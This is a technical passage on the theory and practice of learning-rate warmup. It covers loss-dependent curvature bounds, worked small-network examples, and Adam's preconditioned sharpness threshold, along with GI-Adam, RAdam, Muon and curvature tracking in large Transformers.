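Here L\* is the lowest value the loss can take, and H₀ and H₁ are constants that depend on the network and the data.

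An older condition, which Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, bounds the curvature in terms of the gradient norm: ‖H(w)‖ ≤ a + b‖∇L(w)‖. It explains gradient clipping well. But the gradient norm often rises at the start of training, which raises the bound, so the condition implies that the learning rate should fall just when engineers raise it.

Alimisis and colleagues proved that every loss with a lower bound that satisfies the gradient condition also satisfies their loss condition, with different constants. The reverse is false, and even two-layer networks with a penalty on weight size can violate the gradient condition. The paper also proved that if two functions satisfy the loss condition, so does their sum, which matters because a training loss is a sum over examples. Its example of a sum that violates the gradient condition is less relevant to training, because one of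 the two functions has no lower bound, unlike any ordinary training loss.

### Two weights whose curvature falls and then rises

The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, with loss (y − uvx)². Take x = 1, y = 1 and equal weights u = v, so the loss is (1 − u²)². The Hessian has 2u² on the diagonal and 2(2u² − 1) off it. Its eigenvalues are

- 2 − 2u², along the direction (1, −1)
- 6u² − 2, along the direction (1, 1)

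Training moves u from near 0 to 1. The first eigenvalue falls along the way, the second rises, and they cross at u² = ½:

| u = v | Loss | Gradient norm | Sharpness | 2/λ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.98 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.71 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 2.34 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.50 |

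Until the crossing, the sharpness is exactly 2√L, and the stability limit doubles. The gradient norm almost quadruples between the first and third rows, so a learning rate based on it would have fallen. After the crossing, progressive sharpening begins, and the limit ends at half its starting value.

For a general target y, the switch happens at uv = y/2. If the two weights start unequal, the proof by Alimisis and colleagues does not determine whether the curvature rises or falls for a stretch before the switch. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps, so it cannot describe the edge of stability.

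This result is consistent with the earlier analysis of the two-layer linear network, where a small starting output made the curvature λ rise at every learning rate. λ contains only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian, which is 4u² here and rises from the start. The falling curvature comes from the residual part, which shrinks along with the error and is the larger of the two when the weights are small.

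The condition holds only if the weights are constrained in some way. At u = 10 and v = 0.1, the loss is zero but the sharpness is about 200, and it grows without bound farther along the valley uv = 1, so no H₀ covers every point. However, infinitely small steps never change u² − v², so weights that start nearly equal stay balanced and training never reaches those points. A penalty on weight size has a similar effect.

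### Deeper networks

For a linear network with k weight layers and the squared loss, Alimisis and colleagues bounded the Hessian by adding up the norms of its blocks. Let r be the norm of each weight matrix, s the norm of the input matrix, and L the loss. The bound is

2k²r²ᵏ⁻²s² + 2(k² − k)rᵏ⁻²s√L

The first term bounds the Gauss–Newton part, and the second bounds the residual part. While rᵏs is below (1 − 1/k)√L, the second term is larger. Using this bound on rᵏs to eliminate r gives an upper bound proportional to L^((k − 1)/k). Since the exponent is below 1, L^((k − 1)/k) is at most 1 + L, so the upper bound has the required form. In the two-weight example, the upper bound is 8√L, four times the true sharpness, and the proof covers training up to u² = ⅓.

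They proved similar results for two-layer networks with the cross-entropy loss and a weight penalty, and for a simple Transformer with a single attention layer. Under stronger assumptions, deep networks with leaky ReLU activations satisfy a version in which the loss gap is raised to a power.

An upper bound on curvature does not guarantee that curvature starts high, though. For the three-weight loss (1 − uvw)², the Hessian is zero at the origin. Training that begins near the origin starts with almost no curvature and with the loss near its highest, so the curvature has to rise before it can fall.

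### The learning rate that the ceiling implies

If the curvature stays below M along a step of gradient descent, the step changes the loss by at most

−η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L‖²

The loss therefore falls whenever η is below 2/M. At the current weights, M is H₀ + H₁Δ, where Δ is the loss gap L(w) − L\*, but the ceiling can be higher a little farther along the step. Alimisis and colleagues allow for this with a wide margin:

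η = 1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁Δ)

With H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 10, the rate grows as follows:

| Loss gap, Δ | Learning rate, η |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 0.1 |

As long as H₁Δ is much larger than H₀, halving the gap doubles the rate. Over the whole run, the rate grows by a factor of 1 + 2H₁Δ₀/H₀, where Δ₀ is the starting gap. The rate therefore needs to rise a lot from a poor starting point but hardly at all from a good one.

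This rate is always between a fortieth and a twentieth of 2/(H₀ + H₁Δ), so training never crosses the stability threshold and there are no catapults. In Gilmer and colleagues' warmup runs, by contrast, λ₁ stayed close to 2/η for long periods. The theory explains why a rising rate can be safe without instability, but it doesn't account for the fall in sharpness that instability causes.

### Convergence against a fixed rate

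A fixed learning rate has to be small enough to be stable at the sharpest point, which is usually the start. Alimisis and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that grows exponentially away from its minimum. When H₁ = 1 and the starting loss is 1,000, any fixed rate above about 0.016 overshoots the minimum by more at every step. Near the minimum, where the curvature is 1, rates up to 2 would be stable.

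They turned this into bounds on the number of steps needed to bring the loss gap down to ε. D is the distance from the starting weights to the minimum:

| Assumption about the loss | Fixed rate needs at least | Loss-dependent rate needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | H₁Δ₀(Δ₀ − ε) / [4ε(ln Δ₀ + 1)] | 40H₀D²/ε + 40H₁D² |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | H₁Δ₀ ln(Δ₀/ε) / [4μ(ln Δ₀ + 1)] | 40H₁Δ₀/μ + (20H₀/μ) ln(H₀/(2H₁ε)) |

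A convex loss never curves downward. The convex result for the loss-dependent rate extends to losses whose downhill direction points at least roughly towards the nearest minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μΔ, so the gradient vanishes only at a global minimum. Sufficiently wide networks satisfy this condition. Without any such assumption, the loss-dependent rate improves only the constants in the bound.

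The starting gap Δ₀ multiplies the term that grows as ε shrinks only when the rate is fixed, so warmup with the loss-dependent rate needs fewer steps when ε is small enough. The constants are very loose, however. With H₀ = H₁ = 1 and Δ₀ = 1,000 in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz row, the fixed rate needs at least 31.6/μ steps for each e-fold reduction in ε. The loss-dependent rate needs at most 20/μ, but its bound also includes 40,000/μ steps at the start. The bounds therefore prove an advantage only when ln(1/ε) exceeds about 3,400, and no training run approaches that accuracy.

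The convex row has another weakness, because comparing its two formulas at the same D does not compare them on the same function. On the function that slows down the fixed rate, the starting point is about 1/√(2H₀ε) from the minimum, and the other bound contains the square of that distance.

### A parallel theory with a worked valley

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, arrived at nearly the same idea at the same time. Their ceiling is K₀ + KΔ^ρ, where the power ρ can be any positive number, and ρ = 1 gives the condition of Alimisis and colleagues. Their clearest evidence is a loss in two weights that resembles a river valley:

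L(x, y) = h(x) + ½K₁y²

The function h is quadratic near zero and exponential farther out, so the valley walls become very steep while the floor has constant curvature K₁. With K₁ = 10 and a start at x = ln(1,000)/√10, or about 2.18, the curvature along x is about 3,700.

At a fixed rate above roughly 0.0038, x overshoots to a point farther from the minimum on the opposite side, and the swings grow. At 0.0037, y shrinks by 3.7% per step, so cutting its error a thousandfold takes about 180 steps. If the rate is instead 1 divided by the current sharpness, each early step moves x inward by 1/√10. Six steps bring x into the quadratic part, where the rate has risen to 0.1, and the seventh brings both weights to the minimum. Liu and colleagues tuned the overall scale of each schedule on this problem and found that linear warmup and their loss-dependent schedule gave similar, large speedups over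 the constant rate.

They also proved a lower bound that covers more schedules than the one by Alimisis and colleagues. For ρ = 1, gradient descent with any schedule that never increases the learning rate needs, in the worst case, a number of steps proportional to K₁Δ₀²/ε² to bring the gradient norm down to ε. Starting with a high rate and decaying it does not help, because the first rate still has to be safe at the start.

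For noisy gradients, Alimisis and colleagues assumed that a single set of weights minimizes the loss on every example. Liu and colleagues considered both bounded noise and noise that grows with the loss gap, and found a larger advantage for warmup when the noise grows with the loss gap. Both papers analyze plain SGD, without momentum or Adam.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on a real network was too easy to test the theory. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 six times with each schedule. Test accuracy was 85.9% with the loss-dependent schedule, 85.8% with linear warmup and 85.6% with neither, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points.

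### Measurements on language and image models

Alimisis and colleagues tested their condition on Transformer language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, trained on FineWeb, a large web-text dataset. They used SGD with gradient clipping at 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0001, which kept the weights close to their starting point for a long time. To estimate curvature, they divided the change in the minibatch gradient from one step to the next by the distance the weights had moved, rather than computing Hessian eigenvalues.

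Except in the very first steps, this proxy fell almost linearly with the training loss for much of early training, at all three sizes and for several random starts. The relationship was also roughly linear, but with much more scatter, for a 50-layer residual network and a small vision Transformer trained on ImageNet images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

The proxy is an imperfect measure of curvature because its two gradients come from different minibatches, so their difference contains noise as well as curvature. Each step was at most 0.0001 long, so a gradient difference of only 0.01 from noise could add 100 to the proxy. If the noise shrinks as the loss falls, that shrinkage contributes to the same downward line.

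With higher learning rates, the proxy for the 70-million-weight model fell and then rose, and at a rate of 0.01 it finally oscillated around 2/η. It started rising at the same loss for every learning rate and initialization. About 20% of the total reduction in loss happened while the proxy was falling, so we can infer little from the condition about the remaining 80%.

Models with a depth-scaled initialization started sharper than models with the same variance at every depth. This initialization, used in many modern language models, draws the weights in the attention output and feed-forward layers from a narrower distribution when the network is deeper. Alimisis and colleagues attribute the higher sharpness to starting closer to zero, and suggest that it may be one reason Transformers need warmup. In the two-weight example, starting at 0.1 instead of 0.3 raises the sharpness only from 1.82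 to 1.98, but in Iyer and colleagues' deep networks, smaller weights lowered the curvature exponentially. The explanation therefore holds only if a Transformer behaves more like a shallow network than a deep one. Its shortcut connections make that plausible but aren't proof of it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the Hessian's top eigenvalues by Lanczos iteration in models of 93 and 170 million weights. The eigenvalues were high early in training and then dropped sharply, which supports the basic claim with a better measurement. But at initialization the top eigenvalue was extremely low, and it jumped after the first update. The curvature was lowest when the loss was highest, as in the three-weight example. This is consistent with a ceiling on curvature, but it makes λ₀ useless for choosing a learning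 rate in these models, because 2/λ₀ would be far too high one step later.

When Zhou and colleagues cut warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled near the end of warmup at every peak learning rate they tried, and higher rates gave higher spikes. They trained with AdamW, for which the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled Hessian, but they reported eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian.

The straight line also has limits. Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, point out that it comes from the earliest part of training, where the loss gap is still large. Over whole runs, they found that a quadratic function of the gap fitted their own curvature ratio much better. They studied optimizers such as Muon and Lion, whose updates have a fixed size however small the gradient is. For these, the theory gives a rate proportional to

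Δ / (K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²)

This rises until the gap has fallen to √(K₀/K₂) and then declines, so warmup and decay come out of one formula.

### A warmup driven by the loss

Nobody knows H₀, H₁ and L\* in practice, so Alimisis and colleagues replaced them with a single setting, C. They divide the scheduled learning rate by L/C while the minibatch loss L is above C. If C is 4 and training starts at a loss of 10, the rate starts at 40% of its peak and reaches the peak when the loss falls to 4. This is a much gentler reduction than linear warmup from zero.

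They compared this rule with linear warmup and with no warmup, using Adam or AdamW for the language models, and tuned the peak rate for each. On all three models, the loss-driven rule performed about as well as linear warmup over 10% or 20% of the run, and both beat training without warmup. The ordering was the same for the small vision Transformer. With the 410-million-weight model, however, a peak rate slightly above the best one caused large loss spikes under the loss-driven rule, although training recovered. Linear warmup was less sensitive to raising the peak rate. A likely reason is that it starts at a lower rate, which would matter especially if the curvature jumps on the first update.

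Riabinin and colleagues also built an automatic warmup from their formula. With each optimizer they tried, it matched or beat the best of a range of hand-picked warmup lengths in language models of 124 and 210 million weights. The method needs a guess at the lowest reachable loss. In one test, every guess between 3 and 4 beat the best hand-tuned warmup, but guesses of 0 or of 5 and above did clearly worse.

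### How warmup length should grow with training length

The fixed-curvature model of Topollai and Choromanska also shows how much warmup a peak rate above the stability limit requires. The lower rates during warmup must shrink the error along the sharpest direction enough to cancel its later growth. If α is the peak rate times the largest curvature, the share of the run that warmup must take up is at least

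α ln(α − 1) / (α + ln(α − 1))

| Peak rate ÷ stability limit | Smallest warmup share |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 17% |
| 1.25 | 35% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 2.3 | 100% |

Above about 2.3 times the limit, no warmup is long enough. Even below that, warmup postpones divergence rather than preventing it, so the result holds only for a run of a given length.

For real networks, they fitted a formula with two competing terms. One describes the progress lost to small early steps, and grows with the warmup length W. The other describes error that persists at the peak rate, and shrinks as W grows. The best W is then roughly proportional to a power of the training length T, and the power depends on the peak rate. They fitted the formula to three runs of a 100-million-weight model at each peak rate, using only the first 50,000 steps, and predicted the best warmup for a million steps. These were the final validation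 losses:

| Peak rate | 1,000-step warmup | 10% warmup | Predicted warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 3.339 | 3.311 (800 steps) |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 3.340 | 3.338 (126,000 steps) |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 3.314 | 3.303 (451,000 steps) |

The predictions were good, considering how far they extrapolate. They also show that warmup length matters little when the peak rate is free to vary. The lowest rate with 800 steps of warmup ended within 0.008 of the highest rate with warmup over 45% of the run.

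### Where the three accounts agree and differ

Alimisis and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Topollai and Choromanska all show that a learning rate that starts low and rises can beat a constant one, and all explain the gain through curvature. Topollai and Choromanska take the peak rate as given and derive the best warmup length from it, while the other two theories derive the rate itself from the current loss. In those two theories, warmup keeps the rate low until the curvature falls, and the rate can rise as fast as the loss drops. In Topollai and Choromanska's quadratic model, the curvature never falls, and warmup removes error along sharp directions that steps at the peak rate would remove slowly or amplify.

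Only the loss-based theories can explain training at many times 2/λ₀. In these theories the learning rate can grow by any factor, depending on how high the starting loss is, whereas in the quadratic model it can reach only 2.3 times 2/λ₀. But the loss-based theories explain such training only for networks that start sharp, and Zhou and colleagues' models did not start sharp.

The accounts also differ on how long warmup should last. Under the loss-driven rule, warmup ends when the loss reaches C, which happens at about the same step regardless of run length. At a peak rate of 0.005, Topollai and Choromanska's predicted warmup grew from 130,000 steps for a run of 250,000 to 451,000 for a run of a million. Both accounts can be right if a short warmup is enough to avoid early instability and a longer one brings a small further gain. Alimisis and colleagues trained each model for a single run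 length, so their comparison with linear warmup does not test whether C should change with run length.

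## Warmup with Adam: curvature after rescaling

The warmup experiments with SGD depend on the ordinary sharpness. Adam and its variant AdamW give each weight its own step size, so a different curvature limits the learning rate. A network can have low ordinary sharpness at initialization and still be far above Adam's stability threshold.

### Adam's update

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

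m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, which only prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small in the first steps. Adam corrects this with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t. On the first step m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so every weight moves by almost exactly η, even if its gradient is small.

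### The threshold of 38/η

If v̂ stays fixed, Adam is gradient descent with momentum in the variables u = P^(1/2)w, where P is the diagonal matrix with entry √v̂ + ε for each weight. In these variables, the Hessian of the loss is P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), and its largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. The matrix P⁻¹H has the same eigenvalues, so power iteration needs only one extra division per weight.

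Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error follows the momentum equation from the first section, with η(1 − β₁) in place of η, because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁. The same replacement in the momentum limit, η < 2(1 + β₁)/λ, shows that training is stable if

λ < (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η)

For β₁ = 0.9 this limit is 38/η, or 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. The limit is higher because the gradient changes sign at every step near it, and the running average of an alternating gradient is only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) = 1/19 as large as the gradient itself.

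In real training v̂ changes all the time, so the derivation is only an approximation. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested how good it is in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*. They first trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with "frozen Adam", which holds v at a value taken from the middle of an earlier run. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. With ordinary full-batch Adam it also settled at the predicted threshold, for a range of learning rates and values of β₁ and β₂. Seven other adaptive optimizers settled at the thresholds that the same argument predicts for them. In 2021, Gilmer and colleagues had already noticed that 40/η fitted their Adam runs much better than 2/η, but they had no derivation for it.

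The preconditioned sharpness does not always reach the threshold. At extremely low learning rates it stopped short, but it rose to the threshold quickly once Cohen and colleagues froze v. Small batches also lower the level at which it settles, as they do for the sharpness under SGD. In a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, only the largest batch size brought the preconditioned sharpness close to the full-batch threshold.

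The clearest evidence on warmup comes from an English-to-German translation Transformer. Its learning rate rose to 0.001 over 40,000 steps, so the threshold fell throughout. With batches of 10,240, the preconditioned sharpness rose until it met the threshold, then fell with it. With batches of 1,024, it followed the same pattern but stayed a little below the threshold. A less stable version, with layer normalization after each residual connection, failed late in the warmup.

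Unlike SGD, Adam can regain stability by raising v, which shrinks its steps. In one full-batch run at a low learning rate, oscillations produced large gradients that raised v, and the preconditioned sharpness fell below the stability threshold while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. At a higher learning rate, both fell, as in a catapult. Because v adapts, Adam can move into much sharper regions than SGD can, especially if the learning rate or β₂ is low.

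*Taming Curvature* (2026) keeps the threshold of 38 as its stability limit for Transformers. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) attributes loss spikes to the rescaling itself, and tracks the curvature along the gradient to detect them before they happen.

### Why a flat start can be unstable

Kalra and Barkeshli measured the preconditioned sharpness at the start of training in four-layer fully connected networks. They used all of CIFAR-10, the squared loss and full-batch Adam. One network had a simplified μP, with μP's starting weights but a single learning rate for all layers, and the other had standard parameterization:

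| Network | Preconditioned sharpness at the start | Peak rate, η | Threshold, 38/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified μP | about 10⁵ | 0.003 | 12,700 |
| Standard | about 10⁶ | 0.001 | 38,000 |

The μP network's rescaled curvature started at about 8 times the threshold for its peak learning rate, and the standard network's at about 26 times. The standard network would have been stable from the start only at learning rates below about 0.00004. The ordinary sharpness was far too low to cause instability in either network.

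The high values arise because some components of the first gradient are close to zero, and P divides by them. For example, the two-weight loss with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] has gradient (4, 2) at w = (2, 0), and dividing the rows of H by 4 and 2 gives a preconditioned sharpness of 1.2. At w = (2, −0.99) the gradient is (3.01, 0.02), and the preconditioned sharpness is 100. The ordinary sharpness is 3 at both points.

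At the second point, the minimum along the second weight is 0.02/2 = 0.01 away. Adam's first step moves the weight by η, so at η = 0.1 the step is ten times that distance. In general, the first step is ηh/|g| times the distance to the minimum, where h is the weight's own curvature. The ratio h/|g| is the curvature after rescaling.

A flatter loss does not help Adam. Dividing the loss by 1,000 reduces the ordinary sharpness from 3 to 0.003, but it also divides the gradient by 1,000, so the preconditioned sharpness stays at 100. This is why Adam's preconditioned sharpness was still well above the threshold under μP, even though μP gives SGD a very flat start.

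The measured values also include the bias correction of m, which Kalra and Barkeshli count as part of P. On the first step, this correction multiplies P by 1 − β₁ and so raises the preconditioned sharpness tenfold. In these units the limit for the first step is 20/η, because there are no earlier gradients for momentum to average. Comparing with 38/η therefore slightly understates how unstable the first step is.

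The preconditioned sharpness starts high but falls quickly without any instability. In the example, one step at η = 0.1 changes the second gradient from 0.02 to −0.28. This raises √v̂ for that weight from 0.02 to 0.20, and the preconditioned sharpness drops from 100 to about 10. Kalra and Barkeshli saw an early fall in both fully connected networks and small Transformers that started very flat by ordinary sharpness. A long warmup keeps the learning rate low during this fall. With no warmup, the standard network had a large catapult at the start.

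### Failure without divergence

Warmup let Adam train at higher peak learning rates, as it did for SGD, but Adam failed differently when the rate was too high. Kalra and Barkeshli never saw it diverge. A WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without warmup first failed at a rate of about 0.02, but even at rates up to about 150, its loss stopped improving rather than growing without limit. Some layers or residual blocks output only zeros, so almost no gradient reached the weights.

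Bounded steps are a likely reason Adam does not diverge. In SGD the step grows with the gradient, so an overshoot leads to a larger overshoot. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, which keeps each weight's change near or below η in most steps.

The same division makes an early spike costly. Suppose the gradient of one weight has size 1 at every step except step 10, when a catapult raises it to 100. With β₂ = 0.999, the spike shrinks the weight's later steps by these factors:

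| Step | Steps are smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 |

The gradient is normal again at step 11, but v takes thousands of steps to recover. The same spike at step 5,000 would shrink the steps by a factor of only 3.3, because v then averages over many more gradients. Kalra and Barkeshli found that performance declined well before the failure boundary with Adam, but not with SGD. They attribute this to the spikes that remain in v, and conclude that Adam needs a longer warmup than SGD to stay away from the boundary.

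### GI-Adam

If the problem is a first estimate of v that is too small, a larger one should help. Kalra and Barkeshli proposed GI-Adam (gradient-initialized Adam), which starts v at the square of the first gradient, g², instead of at zero. The first step then goes as follows:

1. Ordinary Adam updates v from 0 to (1 − β₂)g². The correction divides by 1 − β₂, so √v̂ = |g|.
2. GI-Adam updates v from g² to β₂g² + (1 − β₂)g² = g². The correction still divides by 1 − β₂, so √v̂ = |g|/√(1 − β₂).

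On the first step, every parameter's step size is therefore multiplied by √(1 − β₂), and so is the preconditioned sharpness. With β₂ = 0.999 this factor is about 0.032. The steps shrink because GI-Adam keeps the bias correction even though v already has the right size. If the gradients keep roughly the same size, GI-Adam behaves like Adam with a warmup in which the learning rate at step t is η√(1 − β₂ᵗ). This is 3% of the peak on the first step, 31% at step 100 and 80% at step 1,000.

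The measured starting curvature fell to about 2,000 for the μP network and 10⁴ for the standard one, both below the thresholds in the table. These drops are larger than 32-fold, although the original values of 10⁵ and 10⁶ are only order-of-magnitude figures. The initial loss spike in the standard network disappeared.

### Too few samples

Liyuan Liu and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2019, when they introduced RAdam, a variant of Adam designed to reduce the need for warmup. In the first steps, v̂ averages only a few squared gradients, so it is a noisy estimate. If the gradients were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², the average of σ²/v̂ after t steps would be close to t/(t − 2), which is infinite for the first two steps and 1.25 after ten. A few weights whose early gradients are tiny by chance would then take steps far too large for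 their usual gradients. On this view, warmup keeps the rate low until Adam has seen enough gradients, and RAdam reduces the early steps by an amount that depends on the variance of 1/√v̂.

Kalra and Barkeshli's full-batch runs are evidence against sampling noise as the main cause. Each gradient came from the whole training set, yet the preconditioned sharpness still started at 10⁵ or more. GI-Adam also uses no more samples than Adam, since it initializes v from the gradient that Adam would have used anyway. In another test, they improved training by starting v at random values with the same norm as the initial gradients, even though these values contain no information about which weights have large gradients.

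The two explanations have more in common than this suggests. Both attribute the problem to denominators that are too small, and a random starting v also prevents very small denominators. But the experiments do show that Adam can take large steps without accurate information about each weight.

Accuracy separates the two remedies only a little. These are averages over five random starts for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10:

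| Optimizer | No warmup | 4,096 warmup steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 94.15% | 94.62% |
| RAdam | 94.42% | 94.65% |
| GI-Adam | 94.61% | 94.65% |

GI-Adam without warmup matched Adam with warmup. With warmup, the three were indistinguishable, as standard deviations were between 0.1 and 0.25 points.

### Update size and direction in GPT training

In *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) studied the updates rather than the curvature. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps, using AdamW with β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 480 sequences. The learning rate schedules differed only in their warmup. Runs without warmup learned faster at first, then fell behind and never caught up. RAdam with weight decay did better than AdamW without warmup, but did not match longer warmups. This may be because, according to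 an analysis by Ma and Yarats, RAdam behaves roughly like Adam with a fixed warmup of 2/(1 − β₂) steps, which is only 40 steps here.

Kosson and colleagues identified three reasons why early updates are too large, and changed the optimizer to remove each one.

The first is the correction of m, which is exact only if the gradient never changes. If successive gradients are independent and average zero, the correction makes the update longer than its steady value by a factor of

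√((1 + β₁ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ))

If gradients at different steps are independent with mean zero, Adam's updates with β1 = 0.9 are longer early in training than later, by a factor of about 4.4 on the first step and 1.4 on the tenth. "Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training" replaced AdamW with a version of Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount because it uses only the sign of m, the moving average of the gradients. This kept the update length constant, but warmup still helped.

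The second is the angle through which each update turns a unit's weight vector. An update of length 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but turns a vector of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. Weight vectors often start shorter than the length at which weight decay later holds them, so early updates turn them more. Kosson and colleagues made each update proportional to the length of the weight vector and kept that length constant. With this change, warmup still helped GPT-2, though less than before, and it no longer helped two models with the newer Llama design, which had 124 and 209 million weights.

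The third is agreement between examples. Early in training most examples push the weights the same way, so an update changes the outputs of a layer on every example at once. Let φ be the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation of single examples from it, and let B be the batch size. For wide layers, their formula for the squared relative change in a unit's output contains the factor

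(1 + Bφ) / (1 + φ)

With B = 480 and φ = 0.1, an update of the same length changes the output 6.7 times as much as it would if the gradients were pure noise. At φ = 1 the ratio is 15.5. In their measurements, φ was highest at the start of training. When they scaled the updates to cancel this factor, warmup no longer helped, though overall performance was slightly worse. Training without warmup also became the best option when they raised the momentum to 0.98, controlled angles, and made some smaller changes.

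Large early updates can do lasting damage. Kosson and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and multiplied the learning rate by 128 for the first 5 of 205 epochs. The final accuracy fell from 92.1% to 88.2%, and many ReLU units became permanently inactive. Freezing the biases during those 5 epochs restored the accuracy to 92.3%. The inactive units resemble the failures in Kalra and Barkeshli's runs, where whole layers output zeros.

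### Evidence that separates the explanations

Kosson and colleagues point out that curvature is partly arbitrary, since larger weights before a normalization layer lower it without changing the network's function. With Adam, however, the two accounts make the same prediction about this rescaling, because doubling the weights halves both their preconditioned sharpness and the angle of each step. GI-Adam's success does not distinguish between the accounts either, because any theory in which the early steps are too large predicts that smaller ones will help.

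The curvature account has one advantage in that it makes a numerical prediction. In the translation Transformer, the preconditioned sharpness followed the predicted value of 38/η through most of a 40,000-step warmup. The account based on update size makes no such prediction and does not explain the close match.

Kalra and Barkeshli's account of Adam's memory cannot explain the lasting gap in GPT-2. With β₂ = 0.95, the effect of a spike on v halves every 14 steps, so v recovers long before step 5,000. The damage must be in the weights, as the inactive ReLU units suggest. GI-Adam would also help less at this β₂, because its built-in warmup would start at 22% of the peak rate and reach 90% in about 32 steps. Kosson and colleagues found even 100-step warmups too short.

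SGD and Lion also benefit from warmup, and neither uses v, so an explanation based on v alone is incomplete. The explanations probably describe different parts of the same problem. High preconditioned sharpness determines when a step overshoots, while update size and direction affect how much harm the overshoot does. Tracking the preconditioned sharpness while controlling the angles would settle how much each contributes, but neither group did this. Kosson and colleagues also worked mainly with one small model, and they still recommend a short warmup.

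### Muon and other newer optimizers

Muon rescales whole weight matrices. For each layer, it replaces the running average of the gradient, a matrix G, with approximately G(GᵀG)^(−1/2), which scales every direction that G affects by the same amount. In effect, (GᵀG)^(1/2) serves as P, but it mixes weights together instead of treating each separately.

In February 2026, Riabinin and colleagues wrote that no counterpart to the edge of stability was known for optimizers of this type. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, then derived Muon's implicit rescaling and measured the preconditioned sharpness on CIFAR-10. Training was stable even though this sharpness stayed above the threshold that limits Adam and similar methods. They could not determine Muon's own limit.

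An optimizer with steps of fixed length can stay stable with curvature above the threshold, even with a single weight. Suppose the loss is ½hx² and the optimizer moves x by η towards zero at every step. If x starts at 0.1η, it alternates between 0.1η and −0.9η forever. At 0.1η the gradient is 0.1hη, so the curvature after rescaling is h/(0.1hη) = 10/η, five times the threshold of 2/η for a rule without momentum. Neither the oscillation nor the rescaled curvature depends on h. This may partly explain Muon's stability, although a real network has many interacting directions.

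Two other papers from autumn 2026 study the same question. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) covers the wider family of methods that measure step length with non-Euclidean norms, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers language models. For Muon, neither λ₀ nor Adam's 38/η is a safe guide to the largest usable learning rate.

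## Tracking curvature in billion-parameter Transformers, 2026

Engineers can use Adam's threshold of 38/η only if they can measure the preconditioned sharpness while a model trains. *Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe et al., ICLR 2026) describes a faster way to track the sharpness in models with billions of weights and uses it to compare Transformers of three depths. The paper also proposes keeping training stable by starting with half of the layers switched off.

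### The cost of a random start

Power iteration from a random vector gets slower as models grow, because the starting vector is closer to orthogonal to the top eigenvector. In a model with d weights, the top component needs up to ln √d / ln(1/ρ) steps to grow as large as the rest of the vector, where ρ is the ratio λ₂/λ₁. For a billion weights, that is 15 steps at ρ = 0.5 and 98 steps at ρ = 0.9. Each step uses one Hessian-vector product, which takes as much computation as two gradients, so a measurement at ρ = 0.9 takes as much as about 200 gradients on the same data.

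The exact product also requires second derivatives, which commonly used fast attention routines typically lack, according to Kalra and colleagues.

### Reusing the last eigenvector

The weights change little in one training step, so the top eigenvector should also change little. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore start power iteration from the eigenvector found at the previous training step.

Suppose a training step changes the two-weight Hessian from [[2, 1], [1, 2]] to [[2.2, 1], [1, 2]], which raises the sharpness from 3 to 3.105. The old top eigenvector, (1, 1), has a Rayleigh quotient of 3.1 on the new Hessian, so one Hessian-vector product estimates the new sharpness to within 0.2%. Power iteration starting from (1, 0) needs four products to get a closer estimate.

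The first theorem in the paper rests on two assumptions. The Hessian changes by at most L_H for each unit that the weights move, and the gap between the top two eigenvalues, λ₁ − λ₂, never falls below some γ > 0. The angle ε between the top eigenvectors at steps k and k + 1 then satisfies

sin ε ≤ ‖Hₖ₊₁ − Hₖ‖ / γ ≤ (L_H/γ) ‖wₖ₊₁ − wₖ‖

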